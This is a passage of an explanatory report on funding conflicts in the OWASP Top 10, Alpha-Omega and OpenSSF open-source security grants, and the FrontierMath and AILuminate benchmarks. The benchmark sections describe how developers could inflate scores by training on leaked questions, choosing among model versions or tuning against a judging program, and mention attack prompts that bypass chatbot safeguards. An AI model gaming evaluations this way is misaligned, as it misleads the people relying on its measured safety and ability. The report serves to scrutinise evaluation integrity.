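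Under an OWASP handbook, projects "must not unduly promote a specific company, vendor, or organization" (OWASP, 2014). A7 arguably complied, because it promoted a category of product and named no company. In May 2017 the senior employee overseeing OWASP's projects wrote that he had seen no violation of policy and invited anyone who disagreed to submit a complaint. He also called the draft the most open to date and remarked that every edition has winners and losers among vendors (OWASP, 2017).

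He had a point about openness, which is how the problem came to light. The authors had put their names on the draft, released the data behind it for the first time, credited Contrast and Aspect as data providers, and asked for comments until the end of June. Critics could compare the entry with the data and with Williams's blog post before the list became final. But the Top 10 is OWASP's most widely used document, and few other guides would attract so many experts willing to argue over one entry.

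### How OWASP corrected the draft

Williams and Wichers handed the project to van der Stock in late May 2017, and he recruited two co-leaders and a data analyst, Brian Glas. The project rejected the draft in June at OWASP's summit in London. Johansson's presentation *OWASP Top 10 2017* (2018), based on van der Stock's material, sums up the complaint about both new entries as "failure to buy a tool".

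The new team changed how entries got onto the list. OWASP (2017) announced in August that eight of the ten would come from data and two from a survey in which security professionals ranked the four categories they considered most important. The team reopened the call for data and moved the discussion to a public site where anyone could trace a change to the person who suggested it. It also promised advice that developers could follow without paid tools, which was the most direct response to the complaint about A7.

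The evidence grew considerably:

| | April draft | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| Main datasets | 11 | 23 |
| Applications covered | over 50,000 | over 114,000 |
| Survey responses | none | over 500 |

Vendors that sell security testing, including Synopsys, Veracode and Checkmarx, still supplied much of the data, and the survey could not exclude their staff. But a company would find it harder to sway 500 respondents than to employ one of two authors, and anyone who distrusted the analysis could download the data and redo it. The rule of eight and two also limited how much opinion could affect which risks made the list, although the team still relied on its own judgement for parts of the ranking. The three-to-one weighting in OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications gives opinion more influence.

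### What replaced the entry

The final list came out in November 2017 without A7 or the entry on APIs. Cross-site scripting, an old entry about malicious code in web pages, took seventh place. Two new entries came from the survey: insecure deserialization, in which an application rebuilds program objects from data that an attacker has altered, and "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring", which took tenth place. Some categories had ranked higher in the survey, but the data had already put them on the list.

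The tenth entry kept A7's coverage of detecting and responding to attacks but dropped its emphasis on software that blocks them automatically. Van der Stock acknowledged that many people considered the entry a missing control rather than a weakness, as critics had said of A7. He defended it by saying that organisations took more than half a year to detect a breach and that the community had chosen the entry. He also proposed testing for the problem by asking an organisation after an attack exercise whether it had noticed anything. The entry also drew heavy criticism, according to Trend Micro, but OWASP broadened it and moved it up to ninth in 2021.

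So the correction changed who decided whether a missing defence belongs on the list, but did not settle the question. It also removed the close match with one vendor's product. ramimac (2024), in *What happened to RASP?*, judged that RASP, the product category involved, "seems to have sputtered", though a place in the Top 10 might have given it a different future.

### The two-firm rule

According to the debrief from OWASP (2017), participants at the summit also agreed to ask the board to change the handbook for project leaders. Each flagship project would have six months to find at least two leaders from two different firms, to avoid vendor lock-in, "either real or perceived".

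The board does not appear to have adopted it. When the final list came out in November, van der Stock wrote that the Top 10 would always have at least two unrelated leaders and that he hoped more flagship projects would consider doing the same, which suggests that they were not required to. OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), still in force in 2026, requires every project to have two to five leaders and treats leadership as "personal, and not associated with any organization, company, or employer". It does not require leaders to work for different employers, so two colleagues from one vendor could lead a flagship project together. OWASP's *Project Handbook*, still a draft, has no two-firm rule either.

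The proposed wording would have allowed Williams and Wichers as co-leaders because they worked for different firms, even though one firm was the other's customer. Van der Stock's word "unrelated" is stricter, but it would not stop two competing vendors from promoting a product category they both sell. Wilson of Exabeam and Lambros of Zenity, who led the 2026 LLM list, would satisfy either version.

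The reforms also did not bar people with vendor ties from working on the Top 10. Contrast Security's *Brian Glas, OWASP Top Ten Co-lead and Assistant Professor of Computer Science* describes Glas, who analysed the data in 2017 and worked on the 2021 edition, as a part-time adviser to the company's research group. There is no sign that this affected the list, and published data make it easier to check, though OWASP still relies on outsiders to do so.

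## Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF: AI companies pay to secure open-source software

Most of OWASP's sponsors sell protection against the risks its guides describe. The largest AI developers are in a more awkward position because they pay to help open-source maintainers cope with flaws that the companies' models find faster than the maintainers can fix them. The money goes to two bodies at the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

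### Reports arrive faster than fixes

When someone reports a flaw, a maintainer has to reproduce it, decide whether an attacker could use it, write and test a fix, and release a new version. AI has made flaws easy to find, but much of this work still needs a person who knows the code. In Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, Ulises Gascón of the OpenJS Foundation calls maintainers "mostly unpaid volunteers". He cites a count of 88,601 new entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, by 29 October 2026, more than twice the number by the same date in 2025.

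At first, most of the AI-generated reports were worthless. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool that a vast number of programs rely on. The project used to pay a bounty to anyone who reported a real flaw, and AI made guesses very easy to submit. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Stenberg permanently ended the bounty in January 2026 because of the flood of low-quality reports (Poireault, 2026).

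In spring 2026 the models improved, and the main difficulty became the number of reports. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, told Poireault in August that it was receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine. If each takes four hours, the monthly work has risen from 36 hours, about one working week, to 280 hours, close to two full-time jobs. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May that its private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

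The largest public record of the backlog comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a ledger of its findings. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checked the ledger in November. Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the number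 marked as fixed had grown by 15.

Anthropic (2026) reports a higher fix rate on its own dashboard, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws fixed, or about 12 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the figures differ because Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while Garrity counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the truth. Both figures are low partly because many of the reports were new, with more than 60 percent of the ledger's entries less than two months old.

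### Who runs the two bodies

OpenSSF is an industry consortium that companies pay to join. Premier members, who pay the highest dues, appoint representatives to its Governing Board. A separate Technical Advisory Council oversees the technical work, and OpenSSF has its own process for funding that work. It mostly produces shared tools, training and guidance. In November, OpenSSF (2026) announced a guide to using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities.

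Alpha-Omega is a pooled fund that gives out grants. It began in 2022 with money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and now has eight backers: Anthropic, AWS, Citi, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. All except Citi, a bank, sell AI or belong to companies that do.

The funders appear to have a say in who gets the money. AWS writes that through Alpha-Omega "the investing companies can work together", along with maintainers and others, to direct funds to the most critical projects. This gives the funders more formal influence than OWASP's sponsors, who get no say over the budget. When AWS and the Linux Foundation announced new money in March 2026, neither named the people who pick the grantees or explained what happens when a funder has a stake in a grant.

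That influence matters less here than it would for a benchmark or a list of risks. A grant mostly pays for repairs to code that anyone can inspect, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept each repair. A funder could still favour the software its business depends on. Cloud companies run on Linux, Python and Node.js, so those projects are likely to get funding, but the public also benefits because so many other people use them. Projects that matter to schools or small charities but not to cloud companies are more likely to miss out.

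### What a grant buys

Alpha-Omega's grants have paid for security audits, better release tools and full-time engineers. According to AWS, funding in 2025 helped the Python Software Foundation detect malware in its package index, the FreeBSD Foundation upgrade the encryption library in its operating system, and Node.js fix two high-severity vulnerabilities.

Since May 2026, Alpha-Omega has used grants to place security engineers inside open-source communities. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* (Security Engineers in Residence) lists 26 of them across 11 communities, including Rust, PHP, Drupal and the Linux kernel. Alpha-Omega pays for the engineers, but each community's organisation hires them, so the maintainers, not the AI companies, control their daily work. The engineers check incoming reports, remove duplicates, help write fixes and handle emergencies.

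Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly eleven a week each. It extrapolated this from two-week surveys of the engineers, and it counts rejecting a bad report the same as fixing a serious flaw. The security team at Drupal, which makes software for running websites, published 256 advisories between June and October 2026, more than in the previous 30 months combined. Tiffany Farriss of the Drupal Association credits the funded engineers with helping the volunteers absorb the surge. An advisory tells users about a flaw and how to deal with it, so the number of advisories is better evidence of useful work than the number of findings, but it doesn't show how many the volunteers would have published alone.

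### How far $12.5 million goes

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage. The seven funders belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* counts the funders this way. AWS gave $2.5 million, one fifth of the total, so the five groups may have contributed equally. An equal split is one way to avoid the free-rider problem, since each group can see that its rivals are paying too.

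By then Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants totaling more than $20 million, an average of about $286,000 each. At that average, $12.5 million would fund about 44 more, though the actual number will differ because OpenSSF manages part of the money and grant sizes may vary widely. Alpha-Omega had spent about $5 million a year over its first four years, so the new money equals two and a half years of grants at that rate.

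The money would run out sooner if the workload keeps growing. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the 26 engineers would cost $5.2 million a year. The whole $12.5 million would then pay for them for less than two and a half years, with nothing left for audits, tools or further hires. Their contracts last six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme once. At the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which hosts one of the funded projects, monthly CVE entries rose from one in January to 80 in August, and the foundation says the work needs sustained funding.

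Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing. He put more hope in OpenSSF's staff and projects, which could help maintainers process the reports.

### Cash and credits

AI companies also give credits, which recipients can spend only on the giver's own services, in much larger amounts than cash. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for the project of that name. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations is for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million is for the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of widely used programs.

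| Commitment in 2026 | Cash | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF grants (March) | $12.5 million | none |
| Project Glasswing (April) | $4 million | up to $100 million |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund (August) | none | $35 million |
| OpenAI's offer to cyber defenders (September) | none | $1 billion |

The cash column may count some money twice. Anthropic's $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF equals an even share of the March grants, so it could be the same gift. Total cash is therefore between $14 million and $16.5 million. The credit figures also overstate the help for open source. Glasswing's $100 million covers all its participants, and its first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI's $1 billion is for cyber defenders in general. Some support combines cash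 and credits. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports* says that GitHub added $5.5 million in "Azure credits and funding" to its own open-source fund.

A dollar of credit costs the giver less than a dollar, because the company bears only the cost of running its model. It is also worth less than a dollar to most recipients, because credits can pay for a scan but not for a maintainer to read the results, and human time is the main shortage. Cash can go wherever a foundation needs it. The Apache Software Foundation announced that it had used its $1.5 million, together with $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, to start a responsible AI programme that will run for at least three years. Anthropic's January gift to the Python Software Foundation also covered that foundation's ordinary running costs (Willison, 2026).

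Credits can tie a recipient to one supplier. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview. Suppose a foundation scans its packages each month, using 400 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens. Each scan costs $10,000 for input and $5,000 for output, which comes to $180,000 a year. While credits cover the bill, the foundation's engineers write instructions for that model, learn which of its reports to distrust, and build the scans into their release schedule. When the credits run out, the foundation must find $180,000 a year, stop scanning, or redo much of that work for another company's model.

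The supplier also decides who may use its strongest models for security work and under what restrictions. A foundation that depends on renewed credits has a reason not to criticise the company that grants them, even if the company never asks for anything in return.

These ties are not very strong yet. Several AI companies offer free access, and a well-designed scanning tool can work with more than one model. Some credits also pay for exactly what a project needs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the Defender Advantage Fund, which supports patching as well as scanning and asks for methods that other projects can copy. Those methods would benefit the public more if they also worked with a competitor's model.

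### Whether the funders create the work they pay to relieve

Garrity's main complaint is that Anthropic is moving the work of checking reports onto the maintainers it promised to help through Glasswing. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings before it reports them, but the firms can't keep up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, it had sent 3,225 to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

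Curl's experience shows how unchecked reports burden maintainers. Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and assessed 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and the other nine still needed a decision. The 94 percent validity rate that Anthropic advertises covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 percent of the total. It also counts as valid any duplicates of known bugs and any flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

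Anthropic's $4 million in donations equals about $790 for each of the 5,087 reports, or nearly eight hours of work at $100 an hour. That might cover checking a typical report and fixing a simple flaw. But the donations went to a few foundations, so many maintainers in the 680 projects that received reports got none of the money.

The best reply to this criticism is that the flaws were there already. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. If so, keeping quiet about a bug would leave users exposed to any attacker who found it next. The duplicates in Torvalds's inbox support this argument by showing that separate researchers find the same bugs. The danger these flaws pose is harder to judge. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers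 had exploited only two of the flaws, which could mean that the rest were of little use to attackers or that the fixes came in time.

However, this reply justifies searching for flaws, not sending maintainers unchecked reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes GitHub's pilot with Microsoft, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, or about 16 each. Both companies fund Alpha-Omega, so at least some funders accept the criticism. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning service, checks every finding before reporting it and says that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws the service reported. The service stands to gain from the comparison, and 120 reports are much easier to check than 38,000. Still, its results suggest that maintainers fix far more when someone else checks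 the findings first.

Anthropic has also made concessions. It includes a patch with its reports where it can, agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project, and offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude. In its May update, quoted by longform.social, it acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. But from January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, and others after 45, instead of 90. The company admits that this may put more pressure on maintainers. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws, but it forces volunteers to work at a speed set by the AI companies.

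The funders decide how many reports to send, how well to check them and how long to wait, though they don't create the flaws. Those decisions probably affect maintainers more than the size of the grants does. A company could answer most of the objection by paying for enough outside checking to keep up with its scanning, but it would then report far fewer flaws.

### Who gets the fixes first

Between May and July 2026, companies and industry groups announced at least five new programmes to deal with the backlog. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, the security company Chainguard launched Athena, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a financial industry group set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, and Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance. Some of the demand came from banks. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks with access to the newest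 models had found vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix".

Critics object that some of these coalitions give fixes to paying members first. A fix that only members can use is not yet a public good. The delay can also harm outsiders, because once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Members who installed the fix a month earlier are already protected, while everyone else has to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

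Lightwell is the programme most clearly aimed at paying customers. Máirín Duffy, a Red Hat engineer, described its mission as meeting the needs of the company's enterprise customers. Glasswing instead gives its participants early use of the model, which Anthropic calls a head start for defenders.

Some head starts are justified. Software projects have long warned a few large distributors before publishing a serious flaw, so that millions of users can update on the first day. Companies like Red Hat also repair old versions that the original maintainers no longer support, and customers who pay for that work take nothing from the public. A short delay that protects many users is easy to defend, as long as the fix then goes back to the original project. As the delay grows, it looks more like a benefit that companies sell, and their customers gain more from everyone else being late.

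### What changed when Nvidia's alliance got a neutral host

Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop free tools for protecting AI systems, and moved it to the Linux Foundation in September. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed such a group, and now expects the move to make other companies more willing to contribute.

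Since the move, Nvidia's competitors can give code to the alliance without handing it to a project that Nvidia runs, and new members enrol through the Linux Foundation. The move should matter most for the alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, because few companies would want to send such reports to one of their suppliers.

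The Linux Foundation was already a partner when Nvidia launched the alliance, which built on Akrites and OpenSSF from the start. The alliance still depends on its members for tools, models and research, so companies with more engineers to spare can do more to shape it.

Its position on policy still suits Nvidia, too. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents open models as a foundation of secure AI and invites members to help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators. There are sound security arguments for open models, since defenders can inspect them and run them on their own machines. But Nvidia sells chips for those machines, and widespread use of open models would make Nvidia less dependent on a few large AI developers. Regulators are likely to give the same advice more weight under the Linux Foundation's name than if it came from Nvidia.

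Alpha-Omega has the same host and a similar limit. Because its funding is pooled, neither Google nor OpenAI can run it alone, but pooling can't offset an interest that nearly all the backers share. They can readily agree to pay for more engineers to handle AI-generated reports, while they would have much less reason to fund a study of whether AI companies should send fewer reports or release their models more slowly.

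## FrontierMath and AILuminate: benchmarks paid for by companies they test

Benchmarks are harder to fund without a conflict of interest than the repairs Alpha-Omega pays for, which anyone can inspect. A benchmark's questions have to stay secret from the companies being tested, which are often the most willing to pay for it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Google and Meta helped pay for AILuminate, which grades chatbots on safety.

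FrontierMath, a benchmark built by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, measures mathematical ability, not safety. Only twelve of its 338 problems are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But Epoch AI has disclosed the benchmark's funding terms in unusual detail, largely because of a public dispute over them.

### How seeing the questions spoils a score

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has seen its test questions to a student who peeks at an exam. Suppose a model can solve 20 percent of problems of a certain kind, and its developer has trained it on the solutions to 100 of a test's 300 problems. If the model has memorised those solutions, it will get all 100 right, plus about 40 of the other 200. It will score about 47 percent but still solve only 20 percent of new problems.

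A developer that keeps a promise not to train on the questions can still use them to inflate its score. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each able to solve 25 percent of such problems. On a test of 300 problems, luck typically moves a version's score by two or three points, and the best of the 20 will score about 30 percent. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about five points. Frequent testing also helps a developer learn which training methods work, an advantage that rivals without the questions don't have.

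### How OpenAI's role became public

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024 and reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2 percent of it. The accompanying paper did not name OpenAI.

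On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to the paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not mention in that sentence that OpenAI had ordered the problems or could see the answers.

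Those facts came out in January 2025, after one of Epoch's contractors complained online that contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was.

### What the contract allowed

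Under the terms described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission in time for the o3 announcement six weeks later, when OpenAI presented a record score. OpenAI therefore decided when the public would learn who had paid.

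This publication approval was narrow, covering the funder's name but not the findings. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, which is more freedom than many investigators have in industry-sponsored drug trials. But OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had nearly all the solutions. Epoch could not share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so Google and Anthropic could not study the test as OpenAI could.

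OpenAI was responsible for the public secrecy, but the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch alone was responsible for telling only some of them, and it never named the company. According to The Decoder, most contributors thought that their problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them. They needed to know about the company's involvement before they agreed to take part, because someone who wants to help the public measure AI may not want to help one company improve its models.

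Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials in training. As he described it, the agreement did not cover using the problems to compare versions of a model during development. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept to the agreement. A written agreement would have been easier to enforce, but outsiders still could not have checked whether OpenAI was following it.

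Besiroglu also said that Epoch had a holdout set OpenAI had not seen, which let Epoch verify scores independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and "can't vouch" for the o3 score until it had used it. Epoch's published terms confirmed that the 50-problem set was unfinished and showed that OpenAI would receive the problems, with only the solutions kept secret. The safeguard therefore did not exist when Epoch first mentioned it, and the planned version was weaker than Besiroglu had implied. A developer with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them, though that takes far more effort than copying an answer key.

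### Epoch's defence and OpenAI's answer

Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness from the start, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch also defended the arrangement, arguing that good problems are expensive, that clients normally own the work they commission, and that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential. The argument about cost is persuasive, since private funders tend to underpay for benchmarks and Epoch had looked for funding elsewhere. The argument about ownership may be correct but does not explain why OpenAI's name had to stay secret.

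OpenAI's most detailed answer came from one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, in statements collected by the user bruce on the Effective Altruism Forum. McAleese wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1, and had not trained on the problems or anything derived from them. According to McAleese, OpenAI downloaded the benchmark long after fixing the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score honestly. But only OpenAI could observe these events, and McAleese's statements do not cover later models.

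In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored around 10 percent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports several innocent explanations for the gap between this score and OpenAI's higher one. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and it used an older set of 180 problems while Epoch used 290. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The gap is good evidence that test conditions can more than double a score, but weak evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

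### What the holdout set has found

Epoch later finished the holdout set and began reporting scores on it separately. It also added a harder group of problems, Tier 4, with OpenAI's money. This time it withheld 20 of the 48 problems entirely, so OpenAI had neither the questions nor the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
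|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Wholesale memorisation of the solutions is very unlikely. A model that had memorised them would score much higher in the left column in both rows. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher there on the easier tiers but 30 points lower on Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, and five of them were in the held-out set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

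A small advantage is harder to rule out. With 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Even if Epoch had withheld half of the 290 problems, it would still have to reach about 12. A holdout set of this size can be used to detect copying of the answer key, but not a five-point gain that a developer gets by choosing among versions of its model.

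Held-out problems also give the fairest comparison between companies. In 2026, Google DeepMind paid Epoch to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, a benchmark to which a competitor has privileged access. A buyer comparing the two companies' systems should give the most weight to the 20 Tier 4 problems that neither company had.

### Errors in the answer key

Secrecy also kept most mathematicians from checking the problems. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated from a second review of a sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark. Some earlier scores were probably too low, because a model would have lost the point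 for giving the right answer to a problem whose answer key was wrong.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026, which was presumably part of this review. The corrections needed funding, and an accurate answer key helps every capable model. But OpenAI would gain an unfair advantage if reviewers checked the problems its own models had failed more carefully than the rest. Epoch promised a thorough human review of the flagged problems, which reduces that risk. Epoch could reduce the risk further by publishing how it chose problems to examine and how much each company's scores changed.

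### What Epoch discloses now

After the dispute, Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell all contributors about them before they start work. It now states in its FrontierMath reports which problems and solutions OpenAI has. Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, but it also does paid work, which it lists publicly. OpenAI has paid for the original benchmark, the audit and a program that checks answers to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer collection of unsolved problems. The list also includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic.

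Epoch discloses the amounts of donations but not of payments for its work, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI is a repeat client but not how much Epoch depends on it. When Epoch considers a client, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, but this is one of several questions and not an absolute condition. Epoch also reports that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

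Open Problems avoids part of what caused the dispute, because no company can train on solutions that nobody has. A company could still focus its research on the listed problems, but any solution its model found would be new mathematics. Most safety tests can't use this method because they measure how a model behaves, and a developer can train a model to behave well on familiar prompts.

### Who pays for AILuminate and who runs it

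AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems. MLCommons released the first full version in December 2024. It tests chatbots with prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and measures how often the answers are unacceptable.

Google, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm funded the initial work, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that the first results covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because the public was most interested in them. Two of the four, Google and Meta, were also funders. Other sponsors could opt to have their systems included, so sponsorship could buy a place among the best-known models. No rule let a sponsor buy a better grade.

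In the United States, MLCommons has the tax status of a trade association, not a charity. Its board balances academics, small companies and large ones, and anyone can join the working group, which made design decisions by consensus. One of the group's two chairs, Peter Mattson, is both a Google engineer and the president of MLCommons. MLCommons lists the other as Joaquin Vanschoren, an academic. Staff from Nvidia, Meta, Google and Qualcomm helped write the paper. No single company has the control over AILuminate that OpenAI's ownership gave it over FrontierMath, but as at OWASP, companies with a commercial interest in the benchmark's contents help to write them.

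Their shared interest could affect the grading scale. AILuminate gives the top grade, "Excellent", to systems that break its rules in no more than 0.1 percent of answers. It sets the other grades relative to a reference score, which is the worse score of the two safest small models with fairly open weights. If the reference is 2 percent, a chatbot with up to 1 percent bad answers earns "Very Good", one with more than that but less than 3 percent earns "Good", and one with 6 percent or more earns "Poor".

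If every model became ten times worse, the reference score would rise to 20 percent and most grades would stay the same. By design, at least two of the small open models always earn "Good" or better. Ghosh and colleagues wanted the grades to reflect what current technology can achieve, which helps a buyer choose between products. The scale is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether any product is safe enough.

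The choice of prompts also makes the test easier. Version 1.0 uses single prompts from users with little or basic knowledge of how to get around safeguards, and leaves out expert attackers. In a related study, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of improvement. There is no sign that funders asked for an easier test, and a first version can be expected to have limits. Ghosh and colleagues state this one plainly, and MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark for attempts to bypass safeguards. Still, a company could truthfully advertise a good grade to customers who don't know that the test left out skilled attackers.

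### Which prompts stay secret

MLCommons hired outside suppliers to write the prompts and owns them itself, unlike Epoch. It has at least 24,000 in each language, drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, and keeps some in reserve. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Program that judges the answers | Can companies publish the results? |
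|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under licence | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under licence | Confidential | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Confidential | Yes |

MLCommons keeps the judging program confidential because a developer with access could use it to block every answer that would lose a point. At the launch, MLCommons said that none of the graded models had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to this program, according to AIwire (2024). The 12,000 official prompts serve as a holdout set, which is far larger than Epoch's.

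But to test a model that runs on a company's own computers, MLCommons has to send the prompts to those computers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. MLCommons plans to add new prompts periodically and check whether models score worse on them than on the old ones, which would suggest a leak. It can also permanently ban a system whose developer breaks the rules, for example by tuning it to refuse whole topics that the test covers. That would be harder to do if the developer were one of its main funders.

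### Who sees the results first

Developers can take the practice tests privately, improve their models, and ask for an official test when ready. MLCommons describes the online practice test as a very close approximation to the official one, so a company can be fairly sure of its grade before it applies. This encourages safety work, but a company that expects a bad grade has little reason to apply. MLCommons limited this problem in the first release by choosing the four best-known developers itself.

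MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing practice or demo results. This stops companies from advertising flattering scores that MLCommons has not verified. It also stops outside researchers from publishing practice results that show a company's chatbot performs badly, so the public mostly learns about the official grades. Neither the guidelines nor MLCommons' technical guide states whether a company sees its official grade before publication or can withdraw after a bad one. MLCommons could answer both questions by committing to publish every official result on a date set before the test.

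These gaps will matter more as the grades gain commercial value. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It will offer developers practice and official tests as a service and turn the results into a risk label for buyers and managers. Google and Microsoft sell the kind of systems that will carry the label, and KPMG sells auditing and advice to the companies that will read it.

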